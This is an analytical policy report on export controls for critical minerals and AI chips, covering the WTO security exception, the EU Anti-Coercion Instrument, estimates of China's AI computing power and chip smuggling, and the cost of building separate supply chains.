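Whether a measure is proportionate depends on how much civilian trade is lost compared with the military use prevented. Suppose arms makers use 5 of every 100 tonnes of a metal, and officials cannot always tell which buyers supply them. Refusing the 15 tonnes in doubt would block those 5 and deprive civilian buyers of 10, while refusing all 100 would block the same 5 and deprive civilian buyers of 95.

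Equal treatment means applying the same rule to countries that pose the same risk. If it required treating allies and enemies alike, every arms embargo would violate it.

The EU regulation lists similar factors, including how severe the measure is, whether it is part of a pattern of interference, and whether it responds to an internationally recognised concern. Another factor is whether the country imposing the measure first seriously tried to settle the matter by negotiation or in court.

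### What world trade law forbids

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, forbids countries from restricting exports through bans, quotas or licences that have the same effect. It permits export taxes, although China gave up most of its own when it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. Exceptions allow temporary limits to relieve a critical shortage, and measures to conserve natural resources if the country also limits its own use of them.

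China relied on the conservation exception when the United States, the EU and Japan challenged its export quotas on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. It defended its export duties as environmental protection, according to the US Trade Representative's office. The WTO's expert panel, which rules first in a dispute, rejected both defences.

A limit on exports alone does not necessarily conserve anything. If a country mines 100 tonnes and cuts exports from 60 to 30, but its own factories take the other 30, it still mines 100. China appealed only parts of the reasoning on quotas, not the overall finding, according to InforMEA's *China — Measures Related to the Exportation of Rare Earths, Tungsten and Molybdenum* (2014). The final ruling came in August 2014, almost two and a half years after the first American request for talks and long after prices had fallen.

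China now uses licences and cites security, so the argument is now about Article XXI, which lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in three situations: trade in nuclear materials, trade in arms or in goods that supply a military establishment, and war or another "emergency in international relations".

The United States has long argued that the words "it considers" leave the whole judgement to the member. Panels have disagreed:

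- In 2019 a panel upheld Russia's limits on Ukrainian goods in transit. It ruled that panels can check whether an emergency exists, while the member decides what is necessary, in good faith and with a plausible link to its security.
- In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia could cut dealings with Qatar during their diplomatic break. It found no such link in Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute pirates who were copying a Qatari sports channel.
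- In 2022 panels ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs, because a worldwide glut of metal is not an emergency in international relations, and against an American rule on labelling goods from Hong Kong.

The clause on supplying a military establishment has received much less attention, but it suits mineral controls best. It would probably cover refusing gallium to a radar maker, but refusing dysprosium to a maker of car motors would be much harder to defend.

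China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO on 12 December 2022. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* still lists the complaint as pending, and it does not seem to have gone beyond consultations. China said the controls threatened the stability of global supply chains, according to *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*. A USTR spokesman replied that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for national security, as PC Gamer's *China petitions WTO as more countries promise semiconductor sanctions* reports. China may not be pressing the case because a narrow reading of Article XXI would also weaken the legal defence of its own mineral licences.

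Even a clear WTO ruling might not settle a dispute, because the losing country can appeal to an Appellate Body that cannot hear the case, and the ruling then never becomes binding. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of new members. On 24 November 2026, 132 governments proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again, arguing that the Appellate Body had invented rights and obligations, and said it had identified 56 examples.

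Some members have agreed to send appeals to arbitration instead. China, Japan and the EU have joined this arrangement, but the United States and Indonesia have not. A Japanese complaint against China could therefore reach a final ruling, while a Chinese complaint against the United States over chips could not unless Washington allowed it.

### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

Since December 2023 the EU has had its own procedure for answering coercion:

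1. The European Commission examines the foreign measure, normally for no more than four months.
2. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council, where the member states vote, to confirm this. Confirmation takes a qualified majority (15 of the 27 states, with 65% of the population), normally within ten weeks. The Council can also demand compensation.
3. The Commission asks the foreign government to stop and offers talks, mediation or a court case. This stage should normally last up to six months.
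4. If that fails, the Commission can propose countermeasures when they are necessary and in the EU's interest. A committee of member states must approve them.
5. The countermeasures normally start within three months, which gives the other country a last chance to stop. The EU suspends them if the coercion pauses.

The stages take about 15 months in total if each runs to its normal maximum, though the EU can move faster and, in justified cases, act without warning. China's block on Nexperia's exports lasted only about a month.

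Possible countermeasures include tariffs, export limits, exclusion from public contracts, and restrictions on investment, banking and intellectual property. They must not exceed the injury to the EU.

The EU had not used the instrument by February 2026, according to the law firm Houthoff's *The EU’s Anti-Coercion Instrument* (2026), and does not seem to have used it since. Its best opportunity came on 17 January 2026, when President Trump announced extra tariffs, rising to 25%, on eight European allies that opposed an American takeover of Greenland. *The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, found it "difficult to think of a clearer case". Trump suspended the plan four days later, after talks with NATO's secretary general, according to the French Senate's *L’instrument anti-coercition, un bazooka commercial difficile à manier ?* (2026). It is unclear whether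 the prospect of European retaliation influenced him.

GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 paper from the Global Trade Policy Observatory, blames the Council vote. It counts 27 public episodes of coercion against member states since 2016. The broadest involved seven countries, well short of the 15 needed, so the countries under pressure always depended on others that had little to gain from a quarrel. The paper proposes letting the Commission make the finding of coercion, while governments keep control over retaliation. That would remove one obstacle, but governments that would have voted against the finding could still vote against the countermeasures. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, also call the main constraint political. (Schaupp wrote the GTPO paper, so this is not independent support.)

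China adopted a rough counterpart on 22 June 2026. Under the rules, MOFCOM can investigate foreign governments and companies that take "discriminatory" measures against Chinese supply chains, according to the law firm CMS's *China increases pressure by ramping up sanctions and anti-sanctions toolkit* (2026). The ministry can then restrict a foreign company's trade, investment and staff visits. A European carmaker that dropped a Chinese magnet supplier to reduce its dependence might be investigated.

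### The tests applied to four cases

| Test | US chip controls | China's 2026 limits on Japan | China's June 2026 listings | Indonesia's nickel ore ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Security | Security, and an answer to remarks on Taiwan | Security, and an answer to a US list | Development |
| Military link | Strong, but most uses are civilian | Strong for the named arms makers, weak for much of the lost trade | Plausible for most | None |
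| Relief for an unrelated concession | Fails since 2025 | Probably fails | Demand concerns the US list, not the firms' conduct | No demand on other governments |
| Proportion | Disputed | Fails for civilian buyers | Mostly passes | Doubtful |
| Equal treatment | Mixed | Probably fails | Aimed at one country | Passes |

**US chip controls.** The United States demanded nothing from China when it issued the October 2022 rules, so they were an attempt to deny China technology, not coercion in the EU's sense. That changed in 2025. In May the United States required makers of chip-design software to get licences for sales to China, and in July it dropped the requirement after China agreed to speed up rare-earth approvals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the restriction on Nvidia's H20 as a bargaining tool. The United States also sought a share of the revenue from chip sales to China,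 which would not make the chips less useful to an army.

The United States argues that it has withheld the most powerful chips and that rare earths matter to its own security, so it was trading one security interest for another. This is reasonable as policy, but in making the argument the United States admits that the restrictions were negotiable. Proportionality is harder to judge. A data centre can switch from civilian to military work without outsiders noticing, so a rule that allowed sales to every civilian buyer might prevent very little military use.

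**China's restrictions on Japan.** In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's forces might respond to a Chinese attack on Taiwan, and she refused China's demand for a retraction. In January 2026 China banned dual-use exports to Japan's military. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called the ban a direct response to Japanese remarks on Taiwan (Gong 2026, *Beijing bans dual-use exports to Japan over meddling in China's Taiwan*).

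In February MOFCOM (2026) barred dual-use exports to 20 Japanese organisations, including a Mitsubishi shipbuilder, and put 20 more on a watch list. Exporters cannot get general licences to supply organisations on the watch list. MOFCOM said it aimed to curb Japan's "remilitarization" and nuclear ambitions, and that normal trade would not suffer. In June it added another 20 organisations to each list.

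The trade figures do not fit that assurance. China shipped no dysprosium or terbium to Japan in the first five months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). Shipments of some forms of tungsten, which Japanese firms use in tools for car plants, also stopped. Japanese magnet makers sell mostly to civilian customers, so a control on military users should have let much of this trade continue.

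Some evidence also supports China's position that these are security measures. Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* describes the halted goods as mainly defence-related, such as molybdenum powder for missile parts. The Straits Times considers the measures well short of a blanket ban and milder than those of 2010. But exports of germanium, which is used in military infrared lenses, continued much as before.

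It is also doubtful that China treats countries equally. It has paused its near-ban on gallium and germanium for the United States, which has nuclear weapons and arms Taiwan, while tightening controls on Japan, which has no nuclear weapons and does not arm Taiwan. No Chinese official appears to have promised relief in return for a retraction, so whether the controls are meant to win an unrelated concession has to be inferred. Beijing could also argue that Takaichi's remarks are evidence of a military threat. It was still defending the controls in October, after reports that Japan had asked Washington for help with a possible yttrium shortage, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026).

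On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and others to its list of alleged Chinese military companies. Two weeks later China barred dual-use exports to ten American companies and excluded another 46 from government purchasing. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM, 2026) cited security and non-proliferation, but also said China had "no choice but to take countermeasures".

The ministry calls all ten companies "military-related". Most make things like drones, radar or armoured vehicles. MP Materials is a mining company, but the Pentagon is one of its largest shareholders. The case for including USA Rare Earth, which is developing a magnet business, is weaker. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* argues that these two listings target the weakest point of America's effort to supply itself, because both companies need Chinese materials and processing help. If that was the purpose, China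 was protecting its market position as well as its security.

The Pentagon's list mainly stops the Pentagon from buying from the listed companies, so China's purchasing ban is a response in kind. The export ban goes further, and also forbids companies in other countries to pass on Chinese goods, but it covers only ten companies and MOFCOM can make exceptions. Shortening the American list would not make a radar maker less dangerous to China, so the measure makes more sense as retaliation than as a security control. Retaliation is not necessarily coercion. The EU's own anti-coercion instrument relies on measures that hurt another country until it changes its conduct, and the EU considers them lawful because they respond to a prior wrong, which is also how China justifies its countermeasures.

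Indonesia banned nickel ore exports in 2020 to bring refining into the country. By the government's count, exports of nickel products rose roughly tenfold between 2017 and 2022, to more than $30 billion. Indonesia applied the ban to every country and was not trying to change any other government's policy, so the ban was not coercion under the EU's definition.

A WTO panel ruled for the EU that Indonesia's ban on ore exports was illegal, rejecting Indonesia's defence that the ban was a temporary answer to a critical shortage. Indonesia appealed, but the Appellate Body had no members to hear the case, so it stalled. The ban's supporters argue that rich countries also protected their young industries, and that a country selling only ore earns little from it. European steelmakers reply that the ban took away ore they needed. Indonesia could have put a high tax on ore exports instead, which GATT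 allows and which might have had much the same effect.

### Exclusive groups and arbitrary restrictions

China's case against groups such as Pax Silica starts from the WTO principle of non-discrimination, under which a member is supposed to treat every other member as well as its most favoured partner. These groups choose members largely by political alignment, so a Chinese refiner cannot qualify, however efficient it is. American controls on advanced chips came before China's mineral licences, apply to sales between foreign companies, and hold back an industry whose customers are mostly civilian. Exclusion may also cause the supply disruptions it is meant to prevent, because a country that expects to lose its customers has less reason to keep supplying them. Chinese analysts quoted in *EU's reported China trade risk task force reflects Brussels' strategic anxiety* (Ma, 2026) warn that too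 much attention to security erodes trust and adds uncertainty to supply chains.

The G7's main objection to arbitrary restrictions is that they are unpredictable. Companies can adapt to a strict published rule, but nobody outside MOFCOM knows how much it will approve, and approvals can stop after a foreign politician's speech. China's market share is so large that a dispute with one country stops factories in others, as European parts makers found in 2025. At Evian, G7 leaders expressed "grave concerns" about arbitrary export restrictions and retaliation, and said they wanted attempts to weaponise dependence to fail. Buying elsewhere does not deprive China of anything it is entitled to, because customers have no obligation to give it 90% of a market. It may also make disputes less dangerous, because neither side could then close the other's factories.

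The United States and China each do some of what they condemn. The United States restricted H20 chip exports by private letter and threatened to punish allies for their diplomatic position on Greenland. China keeps its own lists of excluded foreign companies and treats Japan differently from other buyers.

The two arguments conflict most directly over the proposed minerals bloc. A tariff on Chinese rare earths but not on Malaysian ones would breach GATT's non-discrimination rule. GATT exempts free-trade areas only if they cover substantially all trade between their members, which a minerals-only bloc would not. Its members would need a WTO waiver or have to invoke Article XXI, the security exception, which China would also use to defend its export licences.

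## Do chip controls slow a rival's AI? The argument examined

The main American reason for restricting chip sales to China is to slow Chinese AI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as half of a strategy. The other half is to build more computing capacity in the United States and partner countries, which widens the gap from the other side. The argument for the controls has four premises:

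1. Computing power limits how quickly a country's AI improves.
2. Export controls reduce the computing power that China obtains.
3. Chinese chipmakers cannot make up the difference soon.
4. The resulting lead gives the United States and its partners enough security to justify the cost.

### Does computing power limit AI progress?

AI developers need chips to test ideas, train models and serve customers, and a developer that runs short has to do less of at least one of these. According to CSIS, training GPT-4 took about 25,000 processors, and training a single leading model could take millions by 2030.

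Chinese developers say they are short of chips. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, not money. In December 2025 DeepSeek reported that its V3.2 model trailed the best American models in world knowledge because it was trained with less computing power. A month later Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research.

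What companies do is better evidence than what they say about their chips, because a developer that trails its competitors has a reason to blame its equipment. In November 2025 Tencent said it would spend less on equipment that year than it had planned, because of the supply of AI chips. Six months earlier it had told investors that it had a strong stockpile, so the shortage has probably varied between companies and over time.

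Efficient methods usually spread, so a lab with more chips tends to keep its lead. If a new technique halves the computing power needed for a task, a lab with 10,000 chips can do what used to take 20,000, and a lab with 70,000 can do what used to take 140,000, so the larger lab is still seven times ahead. This weakens the usual objection to chip controls, which is that clever methods can replace chips, as DeepSeek seemed to show when it trained V3 so cheaply.

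China could also concentrate its chips in a single project. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that progress depends on how much computing power a single project has, and estimates OpenAI's share of the world's advanced computing power at 5% to 10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. A government that pooled its companies' chips could therefore build a leading project even with far fewer chips overall, but it would have to take them from companies that are already short of chips.

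### How much computing power China has

Researchers usually count computing capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's speed at 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. An H20 counts as about 0.15. Like TPP, the unit understates the capability of chips with fast memory, such as the H20.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds up four sources:

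| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figures for legal imports and Chinese-made chips are based largely on company accounts and sales records. The other two figures come from simulations, in which a computer repeatedly picks random values for each uncertain quantity and records the range of totals.

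A second ChinaTalk writer estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need for their known workloads, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two writers didn't compare results until they had finished, but the second admits to a lot of guesswork, so the agreement may be luck. A reader pointed ChinaTalk to a better check, an official Chinese figure of 1.59 million petaflops for the country's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

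Chipmakers have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide since 2022, and the main American cloud companies account for about 16 million, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. The American advantage depends heavily on which chips count as Chinese:

| What counts as China's | China's total | American cloud companies' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.4 million | About 12 to 1 |
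| Those and smuggled chips | 1.8 million | About 9 to 1 |
| Those and rented chips | 2.8 million | 5 or 6 to 1 |

Published ratios fall within this range. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) uses nine to one, and the writer Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

These ratios don't measure the effect of the controls, because China would have had fewer chips than the United States even without them. Before the controls tightened in 2023, China bought at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre products. If Chinese companies had obtained a fifth of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, they would have 4 million from abroad, plus whatever Chinese chipmakers still sold despite the foreign competition. By this very rough estimate, China has 30% to 40% less computing power than it would have had without controls.

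Beijing caused some of that shortfall by holding back imports of the H20 and the H200. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would add about a fifth to China's total.

Rented compute is the largest uncertainty. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and the upper bound is more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate for all sources combined. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes limits on rentals as a matter of consistency with the limits on sales. If the November 2026 rule ended all rentals, ChinaTalk's total would fall by 36%.

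### How many chips reached China illegally

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) made the first careful estimate of diversion: about 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

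Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or were diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for allegations that may be false and for undiscovered cases. If half of the alleged chips reached China and they made up a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be 564,000 (282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25). Epoch AI's more detailed version of this calculation gave 530,000. Its second method, which used estimates of the number of sellers in China and how much each one sold, gave 700,000.

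The estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which is mostly a guess. Epoch AI settled on about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Even in the best-documented case, it is unclear how much reached China. US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China.

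The CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates are fairly close, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. However, such mismatches can arise without smuggling, because importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they were sent. A Malaysian server that reaches China through a third country can therefore appear in China's figures for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China.

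In November 2026 researchers reported signs of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). This is weak evidence of smuggling, because a model trained on rented Blackwell chips in another country could show the same signs.

Smuggled chips amount to 660,000 H100-equivalents, which is only 3% of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of the computing power inside China. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Nvidia used to call smuggling "a drop in the bucket", which is about right for the global share.

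### What Nvidia's chief executive conceded in December 2026

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had long denied that smugglers were getting its chips into China. On 1 December two House committees questioned him in private for 11 hours. His prepared statement said that, to the best of his knowledge, the Singapore-based company Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. According to a senior Democrat quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), Huang had agreed under oath by the end of the day that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China.

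Two days later, Huang publicly told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips," though he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The concession is credible because it was against his company's interest, but it does not show how many chips were smuggled. The House committee's Republican majority said that Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or how much it had earned from them.

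Huang also told senators that he learned in 2024 of a US investigation into Megaspeed, and that the company later did not want Nvidia to look into some of its chips. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia says the Commerce Department never formally told it that it needed a licence to sell to Megaspeed, and lawmakers from both parties are now asking why.

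Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia at first found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips but did not publish a count. The 50,000 chips missing from the first count affect the national estimates because they make up almost 40% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of allegations. Removing them would lower Epoch AI's central estimate by a smaller percentage, because Epoch AI had already allowed for the possibility that none of them reached China.

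Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the licences available since December 2025. He also thinks that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power. If so, the controls have reduced China's supply, but by much less than one would expect from the published rules.

### Can Chinese chipmakers fill the gap?

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips, measured by computing power. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compare its 2026 output with Nvidia's:

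| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | About 6 million |
| Speed of the leading chip | Half an H100 (Ascend 950) | About 3.5 H100s (B300) |
| Total computing power | About 4% of Nvidia's | About 25 times Huawei's |

Huawei's output is still large by Chinese standards. At half the performance of an H100 each, 1.5 million chips add up to 750,000 H100-equivalents, not far short of ChinaTalk's total for all the AI chips Chinese companies had previously produced. ChinaTalk warns that nobody outside the industry has thoroughly tested whether Huawei's chips reach their advertised speeds.

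Without EUV lithography machines, Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot fit as many transistors into the same area as TSMC can, and Somala and Bye expect China's own advanced lithography machines to arrive only after 2030. SMIC also has a problem with yield, the share of chips that work. Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes it, but in early 2025 the Financial Times reported that the yield for Huawei's AI processors was close to 40%, up from about 20% a year before.

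Memory may be an even tighter limit. The United States has restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024, and Chinese makers are only starting to produce it. Without foreign memory, Huawei could be making around 1% as much AI computing power as Nvidia by 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Some of Huawei's existing Ascend chips also relied on foreign-made processors. CSIS estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these before it discovered where they were going.

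Huawei plans to compensate for its weak chips by joining up to 8,192 of them into one system and, from 2030, by stacking processors. Large systems of weak chips use more electricity, which China has plenty of. China has also opened its first fully domestic cluster of 100,000 AI processors, in Zhengzhou (Li, 2026, *GT Economic Investigates*). But Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate from satellite images that Huawei's flagship AI data centre has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

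Chinese chips do better at running finished models, which takes less coordination between chips than training does. Chinese makers had 41% of China's AI server market in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95% in 2022 to 55%, according to the trade website article *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). But Chinese makers gained this share in a market that is short of chips, so the gain does not show that the shortage is over. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030 in both chip speed and total output. This premise has the strongest evidence of the four.

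### How far behind Chinese models are

Wang estimates that American AI models are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. That is consistent with an Epoch AI index based on many different tests, in which the Chinese lag since 2023 has averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen.

Stanford University's annual AI report, by contrast, says China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. An unsigned website, *US vs China*, gives Stanford's figure for the gap as 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, down from 17.5 to 31.6 points in 2023. The figures for the two years seem to measure different things, since the 2023 gaps match results from exams in subjects such as mathematics and programming, while the 2026 figure comes from Arena, a site where users choose the better of two anonymous answers. Two models that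 both write a good email will look equal on Arena, even if only one can do a day's work on a large program.

A large and lasting shortage of chips is compatible with a short lag in AI models. The United States has a sevenfold advantage over China in computing power, but its lead in models is well under a year. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If China's grows at the same rate, it will reach today's American level in about 20 months. If better methods also cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, which is a common rough estimate, the two effects together amount to a 9.9-fold improvement a year. Chinese developers could then match today's American models in about ten months (log 7 ÷ log 9.9 ≈ 0.85 years).

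### What comparison would show the effect of controls

A seven-month gap could mean that the controls work, that they do nothing, or that they have made Chinese developers more resourceful. China was behind before October 2022, and it differs from the United States in much more than chip supply. US private investment in AI in 2025, for example, was 23 times China's. Mistral, a French developer, can buy any Nvidia chip it can afford, yet its models have generally trailed the best Chinese ones, so access to chips is not enough to put a developer ahead.

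A narrowing gap does not prove that the controls failed, either. A lag that shrank from twelve months to seven might have shrunk to two without them. The controls also take time to have an effect, because Chinese companies bought chips legally until late 2023 and were still training models on them years later.

The right comparison is between China with the controls and China as it would be without them. Nobody can observe the second, but researchers could compare Chinese developers that a particular rule affects differently. The November 2026 rule offers a chance to do this, since it affects companies that rent many foreign chips much more than those that own theirs. Suppose both groups were seven months behind the best American models before the rule, and a year later the renters were ten months behind and the owners eight. This two-month difference would be a fair estimate of the rule's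 effect, provided nothing else had changed for only one group.

A similar test could compare how far Chinese models lag on different tasks. If the controls matter, the lag should be largest on abilities that take a lot of computing power to develop, and larger than it was before 2022. No study of either kind seems to exist yet. But it is suggestive that Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told the state newspaper Global Times that the gap between the top models "could persist for quite some time", and pointed to the cost of large training clusters (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

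### What a lead is worth

Supporters of the controls disagree about what a lead would achieve. Anthropic, an American AI developer that gains from weaker Chinese competition, argues that the leading countries will shape the rules for AI, and that authoritarian governments could automate repression on a large scale if they led. Parrack puts less weight on having the best model. He thinks that as AI takes over more work, the country with more chips can run more AI researchers, AI workers and, if necessary, military systems. If he is right, having nine times as many chips could matter a great deal even if both sides' models were equally good.

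The argument is weakest where it moves from national computing power to military power, because a government can give its army priority for chips. One per cent of China's estimated total is 28,000 H100-equivalents, which is more chips than were used to train GPT-4, and each is faster. If the controls cut the national total by 40%, the army could still have every chip it wanted, while Chinese companies and their customers went without. The controls would then restrain military AI only if it came to need a large share of the country's chips or depended on how quickly the civilian industry advanced. Both conditions are plausible, but the size of the gap in computing power doesn't establish either.

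A seven-month lead is also useful only to a government that can do something important in that time. It might be long enough to find and fix software weaknesses before a rival's models can exploit them, but it seems too short to equip an army around a new technology.

### The case for selling chips to China

Nvidia and some members of the Trump administration argue that selling chips protects the American lead better than withholding them. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The argument can also be put in four premises:

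1. If Chinese developers can buy good American chips, they will keep using them, along with Nvidia's software.
2. Their loyalty deprives Huawei of customers, and so slows the development of Chinese chips.
3. The revenue pays for research that keeps American companies ahead.
4. These gains outweigh the harm from the computing power that China acquires.

Developers prefer Nvidia's chips, partly because they have spent years writing programs for them. But Beijing has limited imports because it fears dependence, and a promise of American supply is not very convincing after Washington stopped H20 sales by letter in April 2025.

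Some evidence suggests that a lack of American chips helps Chinese chipmakers. Ma Jihua, another analyst quoted by Tao, thinks a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the move to domestic chips, because companies would have to revise their plans for running models. Software is also becoming less of an obstacle, since developers can already run DeepSeek's V4-Pro model on several Huawei systems.

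The point about revenue is weak at present. CNAS (2026) finds that chip production now limits how quickly companies can build data centres. If Nvidia can sell every chip its suppliers make, a sale to Tencent mostly replaces a sale to someone else. Nvidia is also not short of money for research. In its 2025 financial year, it spent $12.9 billion on research and development and made a net profit of $72.9 billion. The point would be stronger if demand elsewhere fell, or if the company were smaller and less profitable.

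Much of the dispute is about what limits Huawei's output. If Huawei lacked customers, American chip sales to China would slow it down. In 2026 it seems to be limited more by chipmaking machines and memory than by demand, so it could probably sell everything it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market, and Nvidia's H200s would add to China's total supply of AI chips. That could change by the end of the decade if Chinese firms learn to make enough memory. American sales would then do more to hold Huawei back than they do now, but only if Beijing let the chips in.

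## Is separation worth its cost? The argument examined

Governments usually defend separate supply chains as insurance. A country pays more every year for minerals and chips from suppliers it trusts, and loses less if a rival stops selling. The IEA calls the extra cost of minerals a "mineral security premium". The insurance is worth buying if

p × D × r > C

Here p is the chance of a cutoff in any one year, D is the damage a cutoff would do without separate supply, r is the share of that damage that separate supply would prevent, and C is the extra cost per year. (A government that especially fears large losses may reasonably pay somewhat more than this, as homeowners do.)

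### Pricing the insurance for rare-earth magnets

The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* estimates that other countries would have to invest about $60 billion over ten years to meet demand outside China. Repaying that over 20 years at 8% costs about $6.1 billion a year. Running costs would be higher too. China exported 58,000 tonnes of magnets in 2024, according to the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025). At an assumed $50 a kilogram, those were worth $2.9 billion. If sales grow by half by 2035, as the IEA expects for demand outside China, and production costs 50% more than in China, the higher running costs add about $2.2 billion a year. C is then roughly $8 billion a year. This is probably too high, because it counts the whole cost of plants that would also earn money.

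Twice since 2010, China has restricted rare-earth exports severely enough to alarm foreign buyers, which suggests a p of about 12%. But two episodes are too few to estimate a probability reliably, and neither was a complete cutoff.

The damage is much harder to estimate. According to the IEA, full use of China's 2025 controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including over $3 trillion in the car industry. But that is the value of goods that depend on rare earths, and much of their production would continue. If a cutoff lasted three months, a fifth of the exposed production stopped, and 40% of its value were income that nobody recovered later, the damage would be $130 billion. In the trade model of the 2010 restrictions described earlier, GDP outside China fell by only around 0.02%, or about $20 billion today.

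If separate supply prevents 70% of the damage, the $8 billion a year pays for itself at these probabilities:

| Damage from one cutoff | Basis | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| $6.5 trillion | All exposed production lost for a year | 0.18% (once in about 570 years) |
| $130 billion | A fifth of it stops for three months | 8.8% (once in about 11 years) |
| $20 billion | Trade model of the 2010 restrictions | 57% (more than every other year) |

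The highest damage figure is 325 times the lowest, and nothing else in the calculation is nearly as uncertain. Doubling the cost only moves the middle case from once in 11 years to once in about 6. The middle damage figure seems the most realistic, but it depends on three guesses, any of which could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If p is 12%, that figure makes the insurance a reasonable but not an obvious purchase.

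The premium would affect magnet makers far more than car buyers. The IEA calculates that tripling rare-earth prices would add 0.1% to the cost of a car, or $40 on a $40,000 model. The same increase would raise magnet makers' costs by 80%, because rare earths account for about 40% of those costs.

### A stockpile or a refinery

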